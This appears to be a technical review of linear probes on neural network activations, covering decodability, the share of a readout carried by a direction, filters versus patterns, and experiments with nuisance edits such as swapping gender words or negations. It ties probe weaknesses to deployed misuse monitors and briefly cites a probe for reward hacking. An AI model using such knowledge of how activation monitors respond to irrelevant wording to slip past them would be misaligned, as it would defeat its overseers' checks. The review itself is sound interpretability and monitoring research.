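# Whether linear probe readouts track the underlying features of neural networks under input edits

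## What a linear probe reads from a network

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of an input, such as whether a product review is favourable, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, without changing the network. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds at some point in its computation, and AI companies run them on deployed language models to catch misuse. Both groups treat the probe's output as a measurement of the property. Editing the input tests this assumption, because the output should change when the edit changes the property and not otherwise. The result is harder to interpret if the output changes together with a second quantity inside the network that people also take to encode the property, because one may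 account for the other or the edit may have changed both separately.

### Activations and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) from the layer before and produces a new one. The vector at a given layer for a given input is the activation, h. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then computes one activation per token at every layer. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces these models back to word vectors, which gave each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. A modern language model gives the same word different activations in different contexts, so the activation at one token can hold information about the surrounding text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations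 of LLM Activations*, describe activations as lists of raw numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them.

Much work on the internals of neural networks assumes that a property corresponds to a direction in activation space. This direction is a unit vector v such that, for an activation vector h, the coordinate v·h is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) survey the evidence for this linear representation hypothesis in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*. They find much stronger support for the weak version, that some properties have such a direction, than for the strong version, that all do. They also describe the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more properties than its activations have dimensions. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if this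 hypothesis holds, some feature directions must overlap, and an edit that changes one property can shift the coordinate of another.

### Fitting a probe

The probe's output, or readout, is w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations at one layer, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant offset. A researcher runs the frozen network on inputs with known labels y, stores the activations at that layer, and fits w and b to predict the labels as well as possible. A text has a separate activation vector for each token, so the researcher must also decide which tokens to use. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, averages the activations over a text's tokens before applying the probe, while Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, apply the probe to each token and average the readouts. Because the readout is linear, both methods give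 the same result.

Three fitting methods recur in the literature. For a yes-or-no property, with y equal to 1 or 0, logistic regression passes the readout through the curve σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns it into a probability, and picks the weights that make the true labels most probable:

minimise −Σ [y log σ(w·h + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·h + b))].

Least squares suits a property that is itself a number. *LPASS* (2025) gives the example of predicting how many lines a piece of code has. The method penalises the squared error:

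minimise Σ (w·h + b − y)².

The difference of class means needs no search at all. It subtracts the average activation of the inputs without the property from the average of those with it:

w = μ₁ − μ₀.

Setting b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2 puts the readout's zero halfway between the two averages. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used this method on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction associated with reward hacking, which means gaming a task's scoring.

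The mean difference weights each component of the activation separately, giving weight to any component whose average differs between the classes. Logistic regression and least squares fit the weights jointly, so they can give weight to a component that carries no information about the property by itself if it helps cancel noise in another. They can also overfit the training labels when activations have many components and there are few examples, so researchers usually add a penalty on the size of w. Probes from all three methods may predict about equally well but point in very different directions.

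### Decodability

Decodability is how well a probe predicts the property on inputs it was not fitted on. For a yes-or-no property, the usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen input with the property gets a higher readout than a randomly chosen input without it. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For a numerical property, the usual score is R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)²/Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the label, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average label. An R² of 1 means no error, and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average.

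AUROC depends only on the order of the readouts, so a readout can have a perfect AUROC for one property and still respond to another attribute. Klein shows this with a few lines of algebra. Let T be 1 when a text has the property of interest and 0 otherwise, and let N mark some other attribute in the same way. The scores T and T + αN, with α between 0 and 1, both rank every text with the property above every text without it. Both therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when N alone changes. If T marks an unfavourable opinion, N marks the presence of a negating word, and α is 0.5, four short reviews score as follows.

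| Review | Unfavourable (T) | Negating word (N) | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The gadget doesn't work." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| "The gadget fails." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "The gadget never breaks." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "The gadget works." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any cut-off between 0.5 and 1 classifies all four reviews correctly under either score. The two scores would have the same AUROC on any amount of held-out data of this kind.

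The gap matters in practice because probes now serve as monitors. They add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that score every token as the model generates it, so that a system can intervene partway through a harmful answer. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested probes for requests to help with cyberattacks, and their results informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their best probes, which are more elaborate than a linear one, matched language models prompted to do the same job at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. For a linear probe that averages over tokens, this is partly because a hundred harmful tokens in a prompt of a hundred thousand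 make up only a thousandth of the average. Kramár and colleagues also point out that harmful cyber requests closely resemble legitimate defensive ones. A probe that responds to the vocabulary of hacking could score well on its test set and then raise alarms over ordinary security work.

### Early doubts about accuracy

Researchers had fitted classifiers to word vectors by 2015. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the idea to every layer of image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into classes, the error of probes trained to predict the class fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 on the input image to 0.31 at the last block. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones. The error fell because the information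 became easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio also probed an untrained network on handwritten digits and found that its random layers alone cut the error from 8% to 2%, so a probe can score well even when the network has learned nothing.

Another concern was that the probe might learn the task itself instead of reading what the network had learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that tag words by part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the assignments. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer added only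 0.1 percentage points on real tags but made the probe much better at memorising, and the result became a standard argument for keeping probes linear.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, accepted the need for controls but objected to control tasks, which give each word a single random tag. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, whereas the ideal model for a control task only has to memorise each word's tag. A more basic limit for this report is that a probe can pass the control without tracking the intended feature. For example, a sentiment probe that relies on negating words would pass because it would do badly on random labels, as it should.

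Even a probe that has memorised nothing may find information the network does not need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network's sentence vectors with 82.2% accuracy, against 82.4% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that both networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy dropped to about 61% for both, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In an artificial task with strings of letters, a probe could detect a letter that the experimenters had inserted at random and that had no bearing on the answer. These probes had a hidden layer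 and so were not linear, but the objection does not depend on that, because the network had encoded information it did not need.

*Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021; journal version 2022), attributes the problem with probes to their separation from the network. The researcher trains the network, freezes it, and then fits the probe, so the probe's score does not measure what the network does with its activations. Earlier attempts to connect the two by altering the activations had mixed results. In one study, using a probe for singular and plural to adjust activations improved a language model's grammar on hard sentences. In another, removing a highly decodable property did not necessarily hurt the model's predictions much.

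### Tracking, carrying and use

People often conflate three claims when they say that a probe has found a network's representation of sentiment. The readout tracks sentiment if it changes when, and only when, the sentiment changes. A direction v carries the readout if the change along v accounts for the change in the readout. The network uses v if its output depends on the coordinate along v. Any one of these claims can be true without the others, and each needs a separate test.

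Testing whether a readout tracks a feature requires editing the input. For a probe that is meant to detect unfavourable opinion, one test input could be the review "The gadget fails." Changing "fails" to "works" is a target edit, and the readout should drop. Changing "doesn't work" to "fails", a replacement Klein uses, is a nuisance edit. It removes the negating word but keeps the opinion, so the readout should not change. Swapping "gadget" for "device" is a placebo edit, which changes neither the opinion nor the negation and shows how much the readout varies under any rewording. Changing "doesn't work" to "works" would be a poor target edit because it removes the negation along with the complaint, so a probe that had learned to detect negation would respond just as a good one would. Goodfire asked whether its reward-hacking direction was a real concept or a spurious correlation, and one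 of its checks was to look at which internet texts activated the direction most. They included a passage about manufacturers designing computers to be very fast during a speed test but not in ordinary use, which is encouraging. But top-scoring texts show only what raises the readout, and tracking also requires that other changes not affect it.

For carrying, suppose that another team, working from other texts, has found a unit vector v that it takes to encode sentiment. The edit from "fails" to "works" lowers the readout and shifts the coordinate v·h as well. This co-movement is weak evidence that v carries the readout, since a single edit alters many components of the activation at once and the readout may be responding to the rest. One test is decomposition. It splits the change in the activation into the part along v and the remainder, and works out how much each part contributes to the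 change in the readout. Another is interchange, a form of what researchers call patching. It leaves the activation h for "fails" as it is except for its coordinate along v, which it replaces with the value from h′, the activation for "works":

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

If the readout now drops by the full amount, the drop comes through v. If the readout hardly moves, v was only changing at the same time. The two tests give the same number when applied at the probe's layer.

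Neither test says anything about use, because the rest of the network never runs on the altered activation. To test use, the experimenter puts the altered activation back and lets the later layers finish. With a language model one might ask for the next word after "Overall, the reviewer was" and see whether "disappointed" gives way to "pleased". The alteration can be an interchange or an ablation, which removes the component along v altogether:

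h − (v·h)v.

The coordinate along v is then zero for every input, and the experimenter checks what the network can no longer do. Input edits cannot replace this test. Rewriting the review will also change the model's answer, but the change may reach the output without going through v, so Klein limits his results to what a score tracks in the text. That is often enough for an operator who wants a reliable alarm, since the readout only needs to track the right thing on the inputs it will receive. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along v needs evidence that the network uses v.

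Interventions can also be unreliable. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) examined six ways of altering a property in the activations of the language model BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb blanked out. It tested whether each method fully changed the encoded grammatical number of the subject ("boy") while leaving that of the noun nearer the verb ("keys") alone. Every method involved a tradeoff between these goals. Methods that remove a property were far less reliable than methods that write in the opposite value, so conclusions that rest on ablation alone warrant caution. Canby and colleagues judged success with a further set of probes, so their results depend on what those probes track. To address this, they trained those probes on separate sentences, chosen so that the numbers of the two nouns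 varied independently.

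## How a readout and a direction can move together without one carrying the other

Suppose an edit to the input changes the activation at the probe's layer from h to h + Δh. The offset b cancels, so the readout changes by w·Δh. The decomposition test splits Δh into a part along the unit vector v and a remainder r:

Δh = (v·Δh)v + r, with r = Δh − (v·Δh)v.

The remainder is perpendicular to v. Taking the product of both sides with w gives an identity that holds for every edit and every linear probe:

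w·Δh = (w·v)(v·Δh) + w·r.

The first term on the right is how much the readout would change if the edit moved the activation along v and nowhere else. Dividing it by the whole change gives the carried share:

carried share = (w·v)(v·Δh) / (w·Δh).

The share can be less than 0 or greater than 1. It is negative when the remainder pushes the readout against v's contribution and outweighs it, and it exceeds 1 when the remainder cancels only part of that contribution. It is undefined when the readout doesn't change and unstable when the readout barely changes. For a set of edits of the same kind, it is therefore safer to average each term over the edits and then divide than to average the individual shares.

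### A correlation of 1 with 9% carried

A readout and a direction move together when their changes, w·Δh and v·Δh, are correlated across edits. The share of the readout's change that v carries also depends on w·v, which can't be determined from that correlation. Suppose every edit in a set moves the activation along the same line, so that Δh = tu for a fixed vector u and a size t that varies. Then both changes are multiples of t, and their correlation is 1 or −1 as long as neither w nor v is perpendicular to u. This is true even if w and v are perpendicular to each other, in which case v carries none of the readout's change.

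Suppose an activation has two components, and let v = (1, 0) and w = (0.1, 1). In the gadget review example, the first component could rise with unfavourable opinion and the second with the presence of a negating word. Changing "works" to "doesn't work" would then raise both components, while changing it to "fails" would raise only the first.

| Edit | Δh | Change in v·h | Change in readout | Part through v | Carried share |
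|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "works" to "doesn't work" | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| "works" to "fails" | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| "fails" to "doesn't work" | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If an experimenter used only edits of the form t(1, 1), with milder and stronger complaints, the readout and the coordinate would be perfectly correlated. A line fitted to the results would have a slope of 1.1, although w·v is only 0.1. The other 1.0 comes from the second component, which increases by the same amount as the first. Edits of the form t(1, 0) leave the second component unchanged, so the readout moves only an eleventh as much for the same change in the coordinate. With three edits of each form, at t = 1, 2 and 3, the correlation over all six drops to 0.41.

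The share needs to be read alongside the size of the change. The edit with a 100% share in the table barely moves the readout, although all of that movement comes through v. A share of 9% also doesn't prove that the readout fails to track opinion, because the second component could be another encoding of opinion, in a direction other than v. The edit from "fails" to "doesn't work" rules that out here, since the readout jumps while the opinion stays the same.

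No edit to real text moves only one component. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that even a one-word swap is a compound treatment, because it shifts vocabulary, syntax and word statistics along with the attribute the experimenter meant to change. The practical remedy is to use several kinds of edit with different side effects, so that their activation changes do not all lie along one line.

The size of a change doesn't determine how the readout moves either. The changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same length and move v·h by the same amount, yet the readout rises by 1.1 under one and falls by 0.9 under the other. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They take the difference between a model's activations for a question and for a reworded version of it, follow that difference from one layer to a later one, and split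 the result into parts parallel and perpendicular to the original difference. Fixing the sizes of both parts doesn't determine the change in a linear readout, because the perpendicular part can raise or lower the readout depending on its direction. In the language model Qwen3-32B, changing the direction of the perpendicular part but not its size could alter the model's behaviour.

### A readout that tracks at 84 degrees

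A low angle between w and v would be a tempting shortcut, since w·v is large when the two vectors line up. A second example shows why the angle is a poor guide. Let f be the property of interest and n an unrelated nuisance, and let the activation be

h = (f + n, n/10).

Raising f by 1 moves the activation by (1, 0), so v = (1, 0) is the direction in which f changes the activation. Raising n by 1 moves it by (1, 0.1), which is almost the same direction. A probe with w = (1, −10) outputs

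(f + n) − 10(n/10) = f.

The readout equals f on every input, regardless of n, so it tracks f perfectly. The angle between w and v is about 84° (its cosine is 1/√101, or about 0.1). This large angle allows the probe to work. For the readout not to depend on n, w must be perpendicular to the direction in which n moves the activation. That direction lies about 6° from v, so w must lie at least 84° from v.

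Despite the large angle between w and v, v carries all of the readout's change when an edit changes only f, because w·v is 1. The cosine is small only because w is long. But the coordinate v·h equals f + n, so it also moves whenever n does. Someone who took v to be the true encoding of f and checked the probe against v·h would wrongly blame the probe when the two disagreed under nuisance edits.

The direction w may work poorly for steering, which means pushing the activation along a direction to change what the model does. A push of length 1 along w raises the first component by 0.1 and lowers the second by almost 1. If the later layers respond to the first component, this push has a tenth of the effect of the same push along v. It also produces an activation unlike any that the network normally computes. When n has a standard deviation of 1, the second component has a standard deviation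 of about 0.1, so the push shifts it by about ten standard deviations. But w would steer very well if the later layers computed the same difference as the probe.

### Filters and patterns

The same problem arose earlier in brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that researchers were taking a decoder's large weights to show where the brain processes a signal. In their simplest case, one sensor picks up the signal plus a strong disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and a second picks up only the disturbance. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), so the sensor that contains none of the signal gets a weight of the same size as the one that does.

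In another of their examples, two classes have different averages on the first sensor but the same average on the second, and the noise in the two sensors is correlated. The first sensor's correlation with the class label is 0.83, and the second's is 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it weights the second sensor twice as heavily as the first.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the way a signal shows up across the sensors a pattern. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and the suppression can dominate. The pattern for a readout follows from the filter in two steps. Write s for the readout w·h, measured from its average, and describe the activation, also measured from its average, as

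h = as + noise,

where a is the pattern and the noise is uncorrelated with s. Multiplying by s and averaging over inputs gives Cov(h, s) = a Var(s). Since s is w·h, Cov(h, s) is also Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The pattern is therefore

a = Σw / Var(s),

or the covariance matrix times w, up to scale. In the example with f and n, if the two vary independently, Σw works out as (Var(f), 0). The 84° disappears, and the pattern points exactly along v. Filter and pattern are certain to point the same way only if the activation's components are uncorrelated and vary equally, which is rare in brains and in neural networks.

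Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the gap between probe weights and patterns in language models. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning, copied each into a run where the model had to answer at once, and fitted logistic probes to predict whether the answer would then be correct. The probes scored an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Across 150 probes, the pattern was nearly identical to the difference of class means (median cosine 0.99). The cosine between weights and pattern was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of about 73° and 77°, which are normal for working probes.

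A pattern describes whatever the readout responds to, which may not be f. A probe that has learned to detect negation, for example, has a pattern for negation. If f and n tend to rise together in the probe's data, the pattern will also include some of the nuisance's direction, even when the readout equals f exactly. The difference of class means has the same problem. An input edit that changes f but not n avoids it, because Δh then points along (1, 0) regardless of the correlation in the original data.

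Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the difference in steering across a range of directions between the mean difference, Δμ, and a filter that corrects it for variation within each class. These directions have the form (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Σ_W is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the mean difference, and a small λ gives more weight to cancelling noise. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) note in *Pretty Linear Liars* that a heavy ridge penalty on a least-squares probe has a similar effect to a large λ, turning the weights towards the covariance of the probe's inputs with the target. To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the steering strength for each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

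Sadeghi and Becker found that in three language models, the best probing directions for truthfulness and sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the figure was at first 76% to 100%, but it fell to 22% to 54% when they fitted the directions on the same short prompts that they used for steering. Much of this can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference matters. Predictions based on that assumption correlated with the shape of the steering curve at 0.91 to 1.00, but they underestimated some sentiment effects, so other components also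 contributed to steering there.

A probe's coefficient on a direction can differ greatly from that direction's effect on the network. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. For the directions its selection method picked, the estimated effect of pushing activations along the direction was a few percent of what the probe's coefficient implied. Refitting the probe on a different summary of the activations reversed the coefficient's sign for 108 of 361 direction-task pairs, while the estimated effect of the push stayed the same.

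A feature's alignment with a probe is also a weak guide to its effect on the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction of a truth probe flipped a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the sixteen autoencoder features best aligned with that direction flipped only 6.8%. Removing another sixteen that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the output flipped 12.1%.

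### When features overlap

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish two meanings of a feature's direction. One is the perpendicular to the boundary that separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it. The other is the direction from an activation on one side to its counterpart on the other, such as from the activation for a true statement to the one for its false version. The two directions agree if the network's other features are perpendicular to this movement, but they can differ if the features overlap. In the example with f and n, w is the perpendicular to the boundary and v is the direction of movement.

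Overlap also makes the carried share harder to interpret. Editing n alone changes v·h by the full change in n. The movement along v raises the readout and the remainder lowers it by the same amount, so the readout still equals f. The contribution from movement along v can therefore be large even when f has not changed.

Both the angle and the share also depend on the choice of coordinates. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that under standard conditions, two networks with identical outputs can have final-layer activations that differ by an invertible linear map and a shift. A probe can compensate for any such map by changing its weights, which keeps every readout the same. Multiplying the second component in the example by 100 gives h = (f + n, 10n), and the probe that still outputs f is w = (1, −0.1), which lies 6° from v instead of 84°. That rescaling leaves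 the carried share unchanged, but a change that mixes components can alter it. In the review example, replacing the first component with the sum of the two doubles the share for the edit t(1, 1) from 9% to 18%, although the probe's readouts stay the same. A carried share therefore describes how a readout responds in the coordinates that the network computes, so comparing shares across networks is risky.

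### Restoring the coordinate

An interchange measures the carried share. We run the edited input, restore the original coordinate along v by subtracting (v·Δh)v from the activation, and recompute the readout. The carried share is the fraction of the readout's change that disappears, because the subtraction removes (w·v)(v·Δh) from the readout. In the reviews example, the edit (1, 1) raises the readout by 1.1, and restoring the coordinate leaves a rise of 1.0. Restoring everything except the coordinate would leave a rise of 0.1. At the probe's own layer, the test needs only arithmetic on stored activations.

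When features overlap, the restored activation can be misleading. In the example with f and n, the readout correctly stays at f after an edit raises n by 1. Restoring the coordinate along v then lowers the readout to f − 1, an error the edit did not cause. The test is therefore worth running on nuisance and placebo edits as well as target edits.

The choice of v also matters. If v is the probe's own direction, w divided by its length, restoring the coordinate removes 100% of the readout's change by construction, but the test can still be informative about the network's answer. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, ran it on multiple-choice questions, with a probe that predicts whether an option is the one the model will choose. They swapped two options' letters or their texts, restored the coordinate along the probe's direction at the line break after each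 option, and measured how much of the original answer's score this recovered. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after a swap of letters, it recovered 87% when they matched options by letter and essentially none when they matched them by text. After a swap of texts, matching by letter recovered 75% with the single coordinate but only 18% with the entire activation, which can disrupt the answer more than it helps when copied into a context it doesn't fit.

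### Directions in earlier layers

If v lies in an earlier layer than the probe, w·v is not meaningful because the two vectors belong to different spaces. The experimenter has to restore the coordinate along v in the earlier layer, recompute the layers in between, and then apply the probe. For very small changes, the part of the readout change that passes through v is approximately (g·v)(v·Δh), where g, the gradient of the readout with respect to the earlier activation, replaces w.

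Text edits often cause changes too large for gradient estimates to be accurate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) compared gradient estimates with the exact effects of replacing components' activations in GPT-2, an early language model. Four components accounted for 80% of the estimates' error on test prompts. A gradient can therefore be adequate for most of a network but badly wrong for the few parts an experimenter cares about.

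The shares of different parts also stop adding up to 100%. Suppose the layers in between compute max(0, x + y − 1), and an edit raises both x and y from 0 to 1. The result rises from 0 to 1. Restoring either x or y to 0 removes the entire rise, so their shares total 200%. If the layers compute min(1, x + y) instead, restoring either one alone removes none of the rise, so their shares total 0%, even though restoring both removes all of it.

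*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measured how often a language model detected vectors that represent concepts. It split each vector into a component along a mean-difference direction and a remainder, and found that both affected detection. For concepts the model tended to detect, swapping in the component from a concept it tended to miss reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping in the remainder instead reduced it to 44.4%. A researcher who had tested only the component along the direction might have concluded that it accounted for all of the model's ability to detect these concepts.

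An edit changes the activations at many tokens, and later layers can copy information from any of them. Restoring a coordinate at one token leaves the edit in place everywhere else. When Hu and colleagues replaced part of an activation at a single layer, they predicted the result better by following the change in small steps than by using one gradient. A larger gap remained between the effect of the replacement and that of rewriting the question. If restoring the coordinate does not remove the readout's change, either v may not carry that change or the information may have reached the probe by another route.

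### What experiments have measured so far

No published study seems to compare a probe's readout with a direction's coordinate edit by edit, then restore the coordinate to see how much of the readout's change remains. The closest is *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about medical images. One autoencoder feature shifted when rewording a question flipped the model's answer. In one such case, reversing the shift restored part of the original margin between "yes" and "no", while doing the same with ten control features restored 8% on average. This experiment measured the effect on the model's answer, not on a probe's readout, and one case is weak evidence of how often the feature is responsible.

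*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a probe and paired questions. Each pair has one question about whether one thing causes another and one about whether the causation runs the other way. The experiment replaces a coordinate with its value from the paired question. It too checks whether the model's yes-or-no answer flips. Klein does measure the readout after text edits, but he doesn't restore any coordinate.

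*Reading the Room* (2026) intervenes on a direction for confusion, instead of editing the input, and measures the change in a probe's score. The network it studies carries a running state from step to step. Removing the direction changed the score by −0.586, and substituting a value from another real state changed it by −0.761. Both effects were larger than those of all 50 random directions, but this is an easy test to pass because a random direction in a large space is almost perpendicular to the probe's weight vector w. The probe result held in all five networks that the experimenters trained from scratch, but next-step prediction accuracy did not clearly change in any of them. For a probe and a direction v at the same layer, the missing comparison would need only w, v and the activations before and after each edit.

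## Reviews and biographies: edits that change only a correlated attribute

Klein recorded how probes responded to more than 4,000 edits meant to change one attribute of a text without changing the property the probe targets. His results concern tracking, not the carried share. His score T + αN illustrates that a readout can be perfectly accurate and still respond to N. The question is how strongly real probes respond to N, and whether their accuracy is any indication of this.

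### Measuring the response to an edit

Klein calls T the target and N the nuisance. His main measure is CF_N, where CF stands for "counterfactual", the text as it would read with a different N. CF_N is the average change in the readout when an edit adds the nuisance, divided by the gap in the readout that the target makes. For the score T + αN, it equals α. A CF_N of 0.5 means adding the nuisance moves the readout half as far as adding the target would, and a negative value means the readout moves the other way. CF_T measures the effect of edits to the target on the same scale, so a probe that tracks its target has a CF_T near 1 and a CF_N near 0.

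Two other measures need labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. Leakage is how much the readout depends on the nuisance among texts with the same target value. Accuracy on conflicting cases is the AUROC computed only on pairs where one text has the target but not the nuisance and the other has the nuisance but not the target. If it is below 0.5, the readout usually scores the text with the nuisance higher.

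Conflicting cases are worth evaluating separately because using the nuisance can raise a probe's score on ordinary test data. If the readout is T + αN plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, its expected AUROC depends on how often T and N agree in the test texts.

| α | AUROC, T and N agree in 90% of texts | AUROC, T and N agree in 50% of texts | AUROC on conflicting cases |
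|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

When T and N agree in 90% of texts, N is good evidence about T, so the readout that weights them equally scores highest. But it does no better than chance when they conflict. A developer who compared these three probes on correlated test data would choose the worst one.

### Four pairs of attributes

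Klein built four settings from three existing collections of text. The restaurant reviews come from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), for which crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 reviews to change one aspect of the meal and keep everything else the same. In the paper's simplified example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and one edit changes the review to call the lobster terrible. The collection grew to 15,089 texts, and five workers labelled each one. Klein used sentiment about food and sentiment about service as his target and nuisance.

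In the second setting, the target is a person's occupation and the nuisance is gender. The texts come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which gathered 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. The other two settings use Amazon reviews, with sentiment as the target. The nuisance is negation in one, which is correlated with negative sentiment in natural reviews, and first-person framing ("I received this book") in the other, which is unrelated to sentiment.

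For each setting, Klein fitted 70 standard extractors (methods that turn activations into a score) separately to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The extractors include logistic probes and differences of class means, with various hyperparameters, at seven layers of each model. He repeated this with training sets in which the target and nuisance agreed in 50% (uncorrelated), 70% or 90% of texts.

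The crowdworkers wrote the restaurant edits. The biography edits replace gendered words with their counterparts. For the Amazon reviews, a language model proposed phrase replacements that kept every fact and the strength of the opinion, such as "I had failed to receive" for "I had not received". An automatic check limited each edit to 35% of the words.

Two language models then judged each pair of texts without being told which one was the edit or which attribute it was supposed to change. Klein kept a pair only if both models judged that the target had stayed the same, the nuisance had changed, the text was still fluent and nothing else important had changed. Both models accepted 93% of the biography edits, 58% and 68% of the edits in the two Amazon settings, and only 41% of the restaurant edits. Klein also ran placebo edits, which replace words with synonyms.

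### Equal accuracy, unequal responses

With 90% agreement in the training data, the extractors with AUROCs close to the best one responded very differently to nuisance edits.

| Setting | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | CF_N of near-best extractors, Qwen | CF_N of near-best extractors, Gemma | AUROC on conflicting cases, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.46 to 0.89 | 0.26 to 0.72 | 0.44 to 0.69 |
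| Biographies | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| Amazon, negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| Amazon, first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

Small differences in accuracy do not explain these ranges. Klein tested which extractors were statistically equivalent to the best one, to within 0.01 of AUROC. For Qwen, nine restaurant extractors met this standard, and their CF_N ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. On the biographies, 65 did, with CF_N from 0.09 to 0.42. Swapping "he" for "she" therefore moved some occupation scores more than four times as far as others that were just as accurate.

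Near-best extractors on the restaurant reviews had a CF_T between 0.84 and 1.19, so all of them responded roughly in full when the target changed. Their CF_N ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across the two models and the different training sets, a spread that tests of target edits alone would have missed. At the top of that range, editing a non-target aspect of the meal moves the readout almost as far as editing the target.

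More accurate extractors were not consistently less sensitive to the nuisance either. Across the competitive extractors, the rank correlation between AUROC and CF_N ranged from −0.61 for the restaurant reviews to +0.38 for the biographies, both with Gemma. More accurate extractors therefore tended to be less sensitive to the nuisance in the reviews but more sensitive in the biographies. The exact correlations are uncertain because many of the extractors are variants of one another, but the bootstrap intervals for these two both exclude zero. Accuracy on conflicting cases rose with AUROC in all four settings, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.87, but it can't replace CF_N because it partly measures how well the readout separates the target.

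The Amazon results show that the probes' sensitivity to a nuisance comes from its correlation with the target in their own training sets. If probes picked up a nuisance because it naturally goes with the target, negation should have affected them more than first-person framing. With Qwen, first-person framing affected them more, and with Gemma it had the higher top value.

### Correlated data and overlapping directions

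A probe can respond to a nuisance for two reasons: its training data link the two attributes, or the network encodes them in overlapping directions. To separate these, Klein built artificial activations with 256 components,

h = Tu + Nv + noise,

where u and v are unit vectors. The experimenter sets their cosine, c = u·v, and the share p of training examples in which T and N agree. A nuisance edit adds or subtracts v exactly, with no side effects.

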